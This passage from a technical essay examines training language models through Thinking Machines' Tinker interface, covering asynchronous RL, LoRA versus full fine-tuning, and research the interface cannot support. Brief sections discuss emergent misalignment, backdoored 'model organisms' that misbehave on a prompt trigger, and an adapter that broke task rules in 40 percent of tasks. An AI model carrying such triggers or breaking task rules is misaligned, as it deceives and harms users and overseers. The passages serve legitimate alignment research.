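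Most systems limit how many versions old the data can be. Prime Intellect's *Async* sets a default limit of two, which leaves time to send new weights over the Internet. Fireworks AI's *Cookbook*, for a service similar to Tinker, defaults to zero. In late 2025, Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* recommended starting below five.

The choice between synchronous and asynchronous training depends partly on who pays for idle GPUs. Tinker charges for computation used, so a synchronous run takes longer but the user doesn't pay for idle GPUs. On Fireworks AI's dedicated service, the user rents the trainer and the sampler separately and pays for both while one waits for the other.

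In-flight sampling lets a model's weights change while it is still writing a reply. In the scheme in inclusionAI's *Asynchronous RL*, a single reply can span several versions of the model. Tinker did not support this in late 2025 but does now. When a client publishes a new version, replies already in progress can switch to it as it reaches the machines serving them, and new replies start with that version or a later one.

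Switching weights partway through a reply creates a new mismatch. A sampler keeps a cache of intermediate values so that it doesn't have to reread the text for every token. A reply that began under version 1 keeps its old cache, so its later tokens come from version 2's weights applied to version 1's values. No single version of the model would have given exactly those probabilities. The sampler still returns the logprob it used for each token, so the client can still compute a ratio.

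With old data, the ratio combines two different things:

log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Here p_old is the trainer's probability at the weights the sampler was using. The first bracket is the policy lag, which grows as training moves on, and the second is the numerical mismatch. PPO's clip makes the most sense for the policy lag. Tinker's built-in PPO loss clips both together because it compares the trainer directly with the sampler. Fireworks AI's default loop separates them by recording the trainer's logprobs before the update. A Tinker user could do the same by getting those logprobs from an extra `forward` call, sending them to the PPO loss, and multiplying the advantages by a capped p_old/q.

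The client can also detect staleness before it causes harm, because it has both sets of logprobs. One measure is the effective sample size of the ratios, as a fraction of the n tokens:

ESS = (Σ rᵢ)² / (n Σ rᵢ²)

If every ratio is 1, the fraction is 1. With one ratio of 3 and three of 1/3, it is 16 / (4 × 9.33) = 0.43, so one token dominates the update. In Li and colleagues' runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when this fraction, computed for the policy lag, fell below one half. Refreshing the sampler at that point prevented collapses. A simpler check is the average of log q − log p over the sampled tokens, which estimates the KL divergence between sampler and trainer. Thinking Machines has found training stable when the divergence is below 0.01.

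### Three runs on Tinker

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to forecast world events. The training set had about 10,000 questions about whether something would happen by a given date. A separate system researched each question in advance and put its findings in the prompt. The reward was based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward. Forecasts rarely get the same score, so groups of eight replies were enough, with a batch size of 64. Larger batches tended to make training unstable.

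On questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament, training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight and 0 is always answering 50 percent. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the true outcome rose from about 65 to 69 percent. The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, then among the best general models. Without the research and forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

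The comparison may favor the trained model. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, which covers the tournament and the months after it, so it could have learned something about how events in that period turned out. The general models' knowledge ended before the tournament began. The advantage was probably small, because yes-or-no outcomes carry little information, but a test on later questions would show whether it mattered.

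**Surge AI**, a company that builds training data, used Tinker for a much heavier workload. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes training five rank-32 adapters on a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, one for each set of tasks. The training used CISPO with asynchronous sampling and capped staleness at 2 to 8 versions. An OpenAI model judged the results for four of the adapters. The coding adapter earned a reward only if every hidden test passed.

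Scores rose on all twelve main benchmarks, by 4.5 to 13.8 points. The coding adapter improved from 86.9 to 92.1 percent on SWE-bench Pro V2, and the tool-use adapter from 14.8 to 27.5 percent on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks. But the coding adapter was no better than the base model on the older SWE-bench Verified, and its 6.3-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 shrank to 1.6 points, within the margin of error, when the test used different agent software. An adapter trained only on questions about documents gained 8 points on AutomationBench, but it broke the tasks' rules in 40.0 percent of tasks, up from 34.7 percent.

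Mehta and Chen also found that Tinker served the NVIDIA model from two deployments with different weights. The deployments' logprobs for the same text differed by an average of 0.40 per token, a factor of about 1.5 in probability. Mehta and Chen compared each adapter with the base model on the adapter's deployment. A user who didn't notice that there were two deployments could have mistaken a difference between them for an effect of training.

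In the third run, the interface influenced the choice of algorithm. *Allspark* (2026) trained Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small to write parts of a reasoning trace, while a frozen copy of the same model opened the trace and wrote the final answer. *Allspark* states that it used the importance-sampling loss because that loss was built into Tinker. Each of the 72 rounds used 1,536 replies, 32 for each combination of 16 tasks and three levels of effort. The frozen model's text stayed in the sequence but received no gradient.

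### A teacher in place of a reward

On-policy distillation uses the same loop, with scores from a stronger model, the teacher, in place of the reward. The model being trained, the student, generates a reply, and the teacher computes a logprob for each token in it. The advantage of each token is the teacher's logprob minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the advantage is about +0.4.

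On average, this update lowers the KL divergence from student to teacher at the positions the student reaches in its own replies. Ordinary distillation trains the student on the teacher's replies, so the student gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. This update also gives the student feedback on each token instead of a single reward per reply.

The method suits a remote interface because the teacher only has to return logprobs. On Tinker, one call to `compute_logprobs` scores a whole reply, and the client can send the results to the importance-sampling loss as advantages. This token-by-token scoring requires the teacher and student to share a tokenizer.

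### What strains the interface

In its original form, PPO trains a second model to predict the expected reward from any point in a reply. The formula for its basic signal, given in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 4*, is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V is the predicted reward, rₜ is any reward received at step t, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If one step of a proof raises the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, that step gets a δ of about +0.4, while a group comparison gives every step the same credit. But a value model normally outputs a single number, and Tinker's losses work only on logprobs. A researcher could train the value model on their own GPUs, or train a second adapter to answer "will this succeed?" and read off the probability of "yes". Either way, the loop gets slower and more complicated.

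Long attempts make group comparisons slow. Mehta and Chen's coding agents could take up to 250 turns and five hours per attempt, with up to 258,048 tokens of context, and each group needed several attempts at the same task. On a synchronous schedule, one slow agent could hold up the whole run for hours. Even with asynchronous sampling, the slowest attempts come from the oldest weights, so a strict limit on the age of the weights discards them. For their document adapter, Mehta and Chen paused new groups while an old one lagged behind.

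Long sessions also involve sending the same text many times, because the client sends the whole conversation with every turn. If the conversation grows steadily to 258,000 tokens over 250 turns, the sampler receives about 32 million prompt tokens in one attempt. Caching earlier work avoids most of the computation, as long as the agent's software only adds to the conversation. If the software shortens or rewrites the history, the server has to process the new version, and the client may have to split the attempt into several training sequences. AWS offers a service that does some of the record-keeping on the server. The client labels each turn with a trajectory ID, the server records the prompts and replies, and a final call marks the attempt as complete.

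The distance between the environment and the GPUs matters only for some tasks. If each exchange over the network adds a tenth of a second, a coding agent with 250 turns loses 25 seconds out of several hours. A fast game or physics simulation with 10,000 short decisions loses nearly 17 minutes per attempt, which may be far longer than the simulation itself takes. Such environments need to run beside the sampler, so either the provider hosts the researcher's code or the researcher rents machines in the same data centre.

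Reinforcement learning also can't use pipelining the way supervised training does. The next batch depends on the update, so the client has to publish the updated adapter, wait for replies and score them before it can train again. It can avoid sitting idle during that wait only by training on replies from an older version of the adapter.

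## How much is lost by training only adapters?

Every run on Tinker trains a LoRA adapter. Leading laboratories more often use full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. If a model learns different things under the two methods, a result from Tinker may not hold for the models that laboratories release. On small datasets and in reinforcement learning, well-tuned adapters usually learn the intended task about as well as full fine-tuning does, but on very large datasets they learn less. It is much less certain that the two methods have the same side effects, such as forgetting or emergent misalignment.

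### When LoRA matched full fine-tuning

The best-known evidence that adapters can match full fine-tuning is *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, days before the company launched Tinker. The company had a commercial interest in the result, but the experiments were careful. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu 3, a set of instruction-following examples, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of worked reasoning problems. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. They compared losses instead of test scores because losses are less noisy.

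At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell along nearly the same curve as full fine-tuning's. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first but then improved more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

Whether adapters matched full fine-tuning depended on which layers had them. Hu and colleagues had adapted only attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones did not improve results further. The same held for a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with a separate adapter on each expert.

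Thinking Machines Lab suggests that adapters imitate full fine-tuning only if they cover the layers with the most parameters. A small training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another by an amount that depends on the dot product of the two examples' gradients, and those layers contribute most to that product. Tinker's adapters cover them by default.

LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and runs of under about 100 steps seemed to need a ratio closer to 15. Nobody has a good theory of why. Using the same learning rate for both methods puts one of them at a disadvantage.

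Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap widened as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't close it. This is probably because training a product of two matrices, BA, works differently from training the weight matrix W directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so researchers can often avoid the problem by using them.

In reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems, rank-1 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B earned as much reward as full fine-tuning. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data that improved its maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set, and the training curves for adapters of every rank were again nearly identical to those for full fine-tuning. Both methods also taught the model to backtrack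 and check its own work.

### Continued pretraining

Earlier work had been less favourable to LoRA. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths, using either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction tuning on questions and answers (73 million tokens for programming, 103 million for maths).

Adapters did clearly worse than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3 percent of a set of Python problems, and the best adapter, at rank 256, solved 22.4 percent. Full fine-tuning had nearly reached the adapter's score after 4 billion tokens. The gap was wider in maths, where full fine-tuning scored 29.3 percent and the adapter 20.3 percent.

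In instruction tuning on code, adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, and both peaked at about 50 percent. After four epochs, rank 64 reached 41.7 percent and rank 16 only 35.8 percent. In maths, rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning on datasets of pretraining size. Its later *On-Policy Distillation* reports the same problem on a smaller scale. When the company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents, LoRA learned less of their content than full fine-tuning did.

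### Counting bits

Thinking Machines Lab explains why adapters succeed in reinforcement learning and fail in continued pretraining by comparing how much information a training run supplies with how much an adapter can hold.

In a policy-gradient method, the update from one reply is G = A × S, where A is the advantage and S is the gradient of the reply's logprob. S depends only on the model and the reply it happened to sample. Everything the update conveys about the unknown reward function R therefore comes through A:

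I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

Here I is the information that G carries about R, H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, and "history" covers the current model and all earlier training. If a reply is either right or wrong, H(A) is at most about one bit. It is about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and zero if the model always fails.

Supervised training supplies information with every target token. Language models typically have a loss of around one bit per token, so memorising a dataset of N tokens takes about N bits. Earlier research estimated that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. The table applies these two figures to three of the runs above.

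| Run | Information supplied, at most | Adapter | Room in the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on MATH: 10,000 problems, 32 replies each | 320,000 bits | Rank 1, 3 million parameters | 6 million bits |
| Instruction tuning on code: 73 million tokens | 73 million bits | Rank 64, 160 million parameters | 320 million bits |
| Continued pretraining on code: 20 billion tokens | 20 billion bits | Rank 256, 640 million parameters | 1.3 billion bits |

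The first and last rows fit the argument, but the middle row does not. The rank-64 adapter had four times the capacity it needed and still did worse than full fine-tuning, so enough capacity evidently doesn't guarantee that training will use it well. The last row also shows how rough the method is, because at 2 bits per parameter even the whole 7-billion-parameter model could not have memorised 20 billion tokens.

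Later work supports the figure of 2 bits for adapters. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random tokens, which a model can only get better at predicting by storing them. On a small model, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size, which fits the earlier finding about layers. Reaching these totals took up to 256,000 training steps, so an adapter in an ordinary run may store far less than its limit.

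The argument about reinforcement learning assumes one coarse reward per reply, but a finer reward changes little. Mantic's forecasting reward could take many values, but even 1,000 distinguishable levels would carry at most 10 bits per reply.

On-policy distillation gives each token its own advantage, so a 1,000-token reply might supply on the order of 1,000 bits, and a tiny adapter is no longer guaranteed to be enough. Yet when Thinking Machines Lab taught Qwen3-8B-Base to reason, a rank-32 LoRA adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13 percent after supervised training on a large dataset, but by only 6 percent after on-policy distillation. In a separate experiment, a student learned in under 10 steps what its teacher had needed 70 steps of reinforcement learning to discover. That teacher was itself a rank-128 adapter on the same base model, so a rank-128 student was certain to have enough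 capacity to match it. Feedback on every token delivers information faster, but the adapter may not have to store more of it.

The argument also assumes that an adapter needs to store only the information in the reward. S also contains the sampled tokens, which change the weights whether or not they matter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that this noise cancels out over many samples while the useful part accumulates.

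Tan and colleagues found that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, stores some information specific to its training examples. They trained the same small Qwen model on three-digit addition with supervised learning and with GRPO, until both were about equally accurate. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples, and GRPO about 57. A rewarded reply contains the whole answer, so GRPO can store answers the model already gives often, but it could not teach answers the model rarely or never sampled. When the researchers put random two-digit codes in the training data, supervised training stored 92 percent of their information and GRPO stored none.

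Morris and colleagues pushed the argument to its limit with a variant of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76 to 91 percent on grade-school maths, while supervised training reached 83 percent. Part of that gain may be a matter of answer format, since another group had measured the same untrained model at 88 percent. Tiny updates also fell short on harder material. Across six maths tests, a version of Qwen specialised in maths averaged 55.0 percent with 100,000 trained parameters and 59.5 percent with full fine-tuning. (The full fine-tuning scores came from the other group's paper, so the comparison is not a controlled one.)

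### Replications and failures in 2026

The broadest replication comes from Baseten, which sells fine-tuning. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of four customers' tasks. Full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. The average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 per token in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest. A gap of 0.003 means the typical probability of the correct token differs by about 0.3 percent.

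The result also held for mixture-of-experts models. LoRA kept 97 to 100 percent of the improvement on a model with 30 billion parameters, and came within 0.016 of full fine-tuning's loss on one with 235 billion. Raising the rank helped up to about 64 and then made almost no difference. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best one for full fine-tuning, though a wide range of rates did nearly as well. The factor of ten is therefore only a starting point for a learning-rate search.

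These datasets were small, which is where Thinking Machines Lab had predicted a match. They say little about continued pretraining.

Studies of reinforcement learning disagree more sharply. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the hardest DeepMath problems, using the same settings at every rank.

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
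| Accuracy (percent) | 79.3 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3 percent with the same random seed, so the results at low ranks support the earlier finding. The collapse at rank 128 must come from the way training proceeded rather than a shortage of capacity, because a rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can. Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and saw no such collapse with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat accept that tuning for each rank might change which ranks collapse. They also found that larger batches, with correspondingly fewer updates, made even rank 64 collapse.

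The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning is harder to explain away for multi-step procedures. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations that followed a hidden flowchart, such as one for booking travel. A judge model then scored new conversations from 1 to 5 on how correctly the assistant followed the procedure. On the travel task, full fine-tuning scored 4.11, while adapters at ranks from 16 to 128 scored between 2.10 and 2.54. On an insurance procedure with 55 steps, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 and a rank-128 adapter scored 2.10. The scores were much closer on a technical-support task, with 4.50 for full fine-tuning and 4.14 for adapters.

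The adapters usually finished the conversation, but they skipped decisions or left out required information. Yet their loss on unseen conversations was lower than full fine-tuning's (0.81 against 0.89). This matters because most of the supervised evidence that adapters perform as well as full fine-tuning consists of matching losses. O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss goes with better judged quality when the model, data and training method stay the same, but this doesn't guarantee that it does when the method changes.

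However, Dennis and colleagues used only one learning rate for LoRA, and they raised α in step with the rank. The usual factor α/r, with α fixed, averages the contributions of the adapter's r components. Setting α = 2r adds them up instead, so the first updates at rank 128 are about eight times as large as those at rank 16. This could explain why their scores fell at high rank, but it explains the large gap at every rank less convincingly.

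They also offer a structural explanation, which is that the best rank-128 approximation to the change made by full fine-tuning captures only 43 to 51 percent of its squared size. Biderman and colleagues had likewise found that full fine-tuning makes changes with a rank 10 to 100 times that typically used in LoRA. But full fine-tuning may change many weights in ways the task doesn't need, so the rank of its update doesn't show what rank the task requires.

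### Forgetting and other side effects

Two models can do equally well on the training task but differ elsewhere, and the best-studied difference is in how much they forget. In Biderman and colleagues' code experiments, Llama averaged 54.5 percent on general tests of language and common sense after full fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens, compared with 61.7 percent with a rank-256 adapter. In the maths experiments, both methods caused little forgetting, in nearly equal amounts.

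Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause in the weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each with a direction (a singular vector) and a strength (a singular value). Full fine-tuning barely changed the strongest directions, while LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which they called intruder dimensions. This is possible even though the originals span the whole space, because a direction spread evenly over 4,096 of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

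When the researchers then weakened the intruder dimensions in trained models, the models recovered much of what they had forgotten and lost little performance on the new task. This is good evidence that the intruders were causing the forgetting. When the researchers trained a model on several tasks in a row, intruders accumulated and LoRA models tended to forget more. Even on a single task, some choices of α and learning rate made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning at nearly the same accuracy. The intruders disappeared at rank 2,048.

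LoRA does not reliably reduce forgetting compared with full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial loss of old skills with ordinary LoRA, and the adapter that Thinking Machines Lab trained on company documents also lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

In alignment research, a finding about what training does to a model may really be a finding about adapters. Emergent misalignment is an example. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code. LoRA produced broad misalignment 3.41 percent of the time, and full fine-tuning 0.34 percent, which is about the level of noise. The contrast held across four seeds. One interpretation is that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a narrow solution for writing insecure code, while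 LoRA has to reuse a general "bad character" that the model already contains.

Full fine-tuning has produced emergent misalignment in other models and with other data, so the phenomenon does not require LoRA. But how far misalignment spreads may depend on the training method, and OpenAI does not disclose which method produced the 20 percent rate in GPT-4o.

Much of the follow-up work used only adapters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which tests how robust emergent misalignment and its reversal are, compares rank-1 with rank-32 adapters on frozen base weights. In the realignment experiments described in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the researchers merged a misaligned rank-32 adapter into the model and trained a new one on top. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw intruder dimensions build up in this kind of sequential LoRA training. If such realignment proved shallow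 or easy to undo, the cause might be the misalignment itself or stacking adapters.

### Controls

The first control is to tune each method separately. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. The initial comparison, with 15 seeds for each method, was inconclusive. With a better learning rate for each, LoRA scored 84.45 percent and full fine-tuning 84.07 percent, close enough to pass a formal equivalence test.

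A rank sweep is the easiest control to run through a restricted training interface, because the client sets the rank. If forgetting, say, changes steadily as the rank rises, the low-rank result probably won't carry over to full fine-tuning. A flat result is weaker evidence than it looks, because adapters may use a smaller share of their rank as the rank grows, as *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) warns. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, raising the rank from 8 to 256 raised the effective number of directions in the update, or its effective rank, only from about 5 to 18. Researchers should therefore also measure the effective rank, which they can do from the downloaded adapter alone.

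Even after testing a range of adapter ranks, researchers need to compare adapter training with full training on a model small enough for their own GPUs. The two trained models should be equally good at the intended task before researchers compare their side effects, because a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less too. The comparison should also measure the behaviour being studied, not just the loss.

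Averages over many tasks can hide disagreement between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), a study of how training on one task or language affects others, includes a small comparison of the two methods. The average difference between them was almost zero, and the researchers concluded that LoRA was an essentially unbiased stand-in for full fine-tuning. But the methods agreed on whether a given effect was positive or negative in only about 67 percent of cases. The researchers also used the same optimisation settings for both.

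To check whether intruder dimensions caused forgetting, researchers can repeat the test of weakening them and seeing whether the lost behaviour returns. This requires the base model's weights as well as the adapter, so a Tinker user can do it with a public model, but if the weights are secret, the provider would have to run the test.

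## Which research does not fit through the interface?

Tinker works well for research that changes what a model learns from, but much less well for research that changes the model's structure or examines its internals. The table shows which common kinds of research could be done with Tinker's calls alone in November 2026.

| Research | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data and reward studies | Fits | The client chooses every example and can compute every reward |
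| Training model organisms of misalignment | Fits | They need only unusual data or rewards |
| New losses | Fits at a cost | Many take an extra forward pass, and the loss can use only logprobs |
| Continued pretraining | Fits at a cost | Adapters learn less than full fine-tuning from very large datasets |
| Rough influence scores for training examples | Fits at a cost | They take extra passes over the dataset and ignore curvature |
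| New optimizers | Does not fit | The server computes the update and offers only AdamW and Dimuon |
| Architecture changes | Does not fit | They alter a computation that all users share |
| New output heads | Does not fit | A head needs the model's final activations, which stay on the server |
| New vocabularies | Does not fit | They change the size of matrices that all users share |
| Pretraining from scratch | Does not fit | Every run starts from a trained base model, which stays frozen |
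| Pruning and quantization | Does not fit | They change the base weights |
| Exact influence functions | Does not fit | Each example's gradient is as large as the adapter, and the server returns none |
| Probing and steering activations | Does not fit | No call returns or changes activations |
| Edits to chosen weights | Does not fit | No training call accepts weight values from the client |

These conclusions apply only to work done through the remote calls. Because Tinker's base models are public, a user with enough GPUs can download a trained adapter, combine it with the base model, and probe or prune the result outside Tinker.

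### Data, rewards and model organisms

In November 2025 Thinking Machines listed seven projects it hoped Tinker users would try. All seven vary the data, the reward or the way one model learns from another. One would train a joke writer against a joke evaluator. Another would compare two ways of using a judge that picks the better of two replies: rewarding the model directly with the judge's verdicts, or first training a separate reward model on preferences.

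A third project would test the company's argument about how much information a reward carries by using reinforcement learning to teach a model a random number sequence. A random 20-digit number contains about 66 bits. If the reward is the number of correct digits, it has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits, so the model needs at least 16 replies to learn the number. If the reward is 1 only for a perfect answer, the model will almost never earn it, so it will learn nothing. Tinker suits this experiment because the researcher can change the reward function without touching the server.

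A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study the flaw or test ways of detecting it. One example is the version of GPT-4o that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a trigger, which researchers could make with just a training file.

LoRA can leave distinctive new directions in the weights, so a detector that examines a model's internals might learn to recognise the adapter instead of the flaw it is meant to find. Researchers can check for this by testing the detector on adapters trained on harmless data.

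### Optimizers

With `optim_step`, a researcher sends settings, and the server does the arithmetic. The settings allow more variety than the short list of optimizers suggests. If β₁, β₂ and the weight decay λ are all zero, AdamW's update becomes

θ ← θ − η g / (|g| + ε)

With a tiny ε, every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by about η, regardless of the gradient's size. With an ε of 1,000 and gradients far smaller than that, the update is almost exactly ηg/1,000, which is plain gradient descent. Raising β₁ to 0.9 adds momentum. This works only if the server accepts such unusual settings.

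Changing AdamW's settings cannot produce an optimizer that treats a matrix as a whole, for example by factoring its gradient, because AdamW handles each number separately. The client could compute a new update from downloaded adapters, but the Thinking Machines Lab documentation lists no training call that would write the result back. Tinker users therefore could not have added a matrix optimizer such as Dimuon themselves.

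### Architectures, output heads and vocabularies

*Scaling LLM Post-Training at Netflix* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why Netflix built its own training framework. According to the paper, tools such as Tinker work well for standard chat and instruction tuning but can limit deeper experimentation. Netflix's projects often needed custom output heads, larger or unusual vocabularies, or models pretrained from scratch on sequences that are not natural language, such as records of members' activity on the service. The paper does not report any attempt to run these projects on Tinker, but Tinker's documented calls support none of the three.

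The underlying obstacle is that users share one copy of the model. For each adapted matrix, the server computes Wx + (α/r)BAx. Every user has a different A and B, but W and the order of operations are the same for everyone, so the server can process many users' requests together. It can also use GPU programs compiled for those operations and matrix shapes. A researcher who wants to add a layer or replace the attention mechanism needs a different computation, so the server would have to run that researcher's requests separately, on another copy of the model.

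Netflix found that some vocabulary sizes gave the model's last layer a matrix shape that made the GPU software switch to a slower program, which tripled that layer's running time. Its framework now pads vocabularies to a multiple of 64, so a vocabulary of 128,010 tokens would become 128,064.

An output head is the part of a model that turns its final activations into an answer. The standard head produces a logit for every token. A recommendation system might instead use a head with one output per film, which could score 10,000 films in a single pass. A custom head can take little storage: one with a single output would need 8,192 weights on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But the head needs access to the final activations and must send derivatives back through them during training, and Tinker's calls don't support either step.

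Users can sometimes replace a small head with ordinary tokens. They can train the model to answer "yes" or "no" and read the two logprobs, or train it to write a category's name, as Thinking Machines did with photographs. Scoring 10,000 films this way would take far more computation than using a head, because the model would have to process each title as a possible reply.

A new vocabulary changes the matrices at both ends of the model. Netflix uses semantic IDs, short sequences of codes that describe an item's content. Adding 10,000 codes to the Llama model would add about 82 million numbers to the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and another 82 million to the one that turns the final activations into logits. A LoRA adapter can't supply them because its update, BA, has the same shape as the matrix it corrects. Adding the codes to the shared matrices would affect other users, since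 softmax divides by a total over the whole vocabulary. The server could give each user private rows, but then it would have to handle a different number of logits for each user in a batch.

The workaround is to spell the codes with existing tokens. If a four-code ID takes 12 existing tokens instead of four new ones, a viewing history of 200 items grows from 800 tokens to 2,400.

Researchers sometimes need this freedom to discover that the standard design is better. *Personalized LLM Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Rastogi, 2026) compared two ways of recommending items from a large streaming catalogue: generating an ID's codes in order with the standard head, and predicting them all at once with dedicated heads. The standard head did better on ranking and on questions about content, and cost about 2.6 times less to train on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The dedicated heads were better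 only on inference speed. A researcher limited to Tinker's head could not have run this comparison. Rastogi also traced a loss of general language ability to the new vocabulary, and used reinforcement learning to address the loss.

The in-house framework that Li and colleagues use at Netflix can also train only the architectures its engineers have chosen to support, because they rewrite each model family in a common form to make training faster. AI coding agents now do much of the rewriting, and the rewritten model must produce nearly the same logits as the original on random inputs. Netflix can add architectures itself, whereas Tinker's users have to ask the provider.

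Running its own framework also lets Netflix tune performance for its data. Its sequences vary greatly in length, so GPUs that finish early wait for the others. Packing short sequences together during training let Netflix process up to 4.7 times as many useful tokens per second on its most uneven dataset.

### Changes to the base weights

Tinker doesn't support pretraining, which starts from random weights and trains all of them. According to the Thinking Machines Lab reference, Tinker can create a training client only from a named base model or a saved checkpoint. Even if it offered a base model with random weights, LoRA would leave the model's random matrices frozen.

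Pruning removes weights that a model can do without, and quantization stores weights in fewer bits, usually to make the model smaller or faster. An adapter could cancel some base weights, but the server would still store them and multiply by them, so the model would be no smaller or faster. Quantization also gives each weight a different rounding error, and a low-rank adapter cannot reproduce millions of unrelated errors.

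Edits to chosen weights come much closer to fitting. Some methods for changing a fact that a model recalls add a rank-one matrix to a feed-forward layer, which a LoRA adapter can represent exactly. Removing a neuron by setting its column of the feed-forward "down" matrix to zero is also a rank-one change, so a rank-32 adapter could remove 32 neurons from every layer.

The interface has no call that writes those numbers into the adapter. The client can train the model towards a behaviour, but its finest control over where the change happens is choosing whether to adapt the attention, feed-forward or unembedding layers. A provider could add such a call without changing the shared model. If the model is secret, though, the researcher would still need to know its weights or activations to compute the edit.

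### Influence functions

When a model misbehaves, a researcher may want to know which training examples were responsible. Influence functions estimate this. For training example i and a test question, the influence is

Iᵢ = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, g_test is the gradient of the loss on the test question, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive value means giving the example more weight in training would lower the loss on the test question. H has one row and one column for each trained parameter, so researchers approximate it.

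Tinker's `forward_backward` adds up the gradients from a whole batch, and nobody can recover the separate gradients from their sum. The client could send one example at a time, but the gradient would stay on the server. Each gradient for the Llama adapter is 0.83 GB, so returning one for each of the 6,000 insecure-code examples in the emergent misalignment study would require about 5 TB of data transfer. A provider could reduce this by compressing each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. At 4,096 numbers per example, the gradients for the same dataset would total about 49 MB.

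Without help from the provider, a client can still estimate a simpler score, the dot product gᵢ · g_test, which leaves out H. It takes one small step of plain gradient descent on the test question, then checks how the loss on each training example has changed:

Lᵢ(θ − ηg_test) ≈ Lᵢ(θ) − η gᵢ · g_test

Suppose η is 0.01 and the loss on one example falls from 1.200 to 1.194. The dot product is then about 0.006 / 0.01 = 0.6. The client needs one `forward` pass over the dataset before the step and one after it, and receives only logprobs. For another test question, it restores the checkpoint, takes a new step and repeats only the second pass. The step must be small enough for the approximation to hold, but large enough for the changes in loss to exceed rounding errors. The method also requires the server to accept the settings that turn AdamW into plain gradient descent.

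### An interface for looking inside models

Interpretability research needs a model's activations, which Tinker never returns. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier on the activations to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether a statement is true. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how its answers change.

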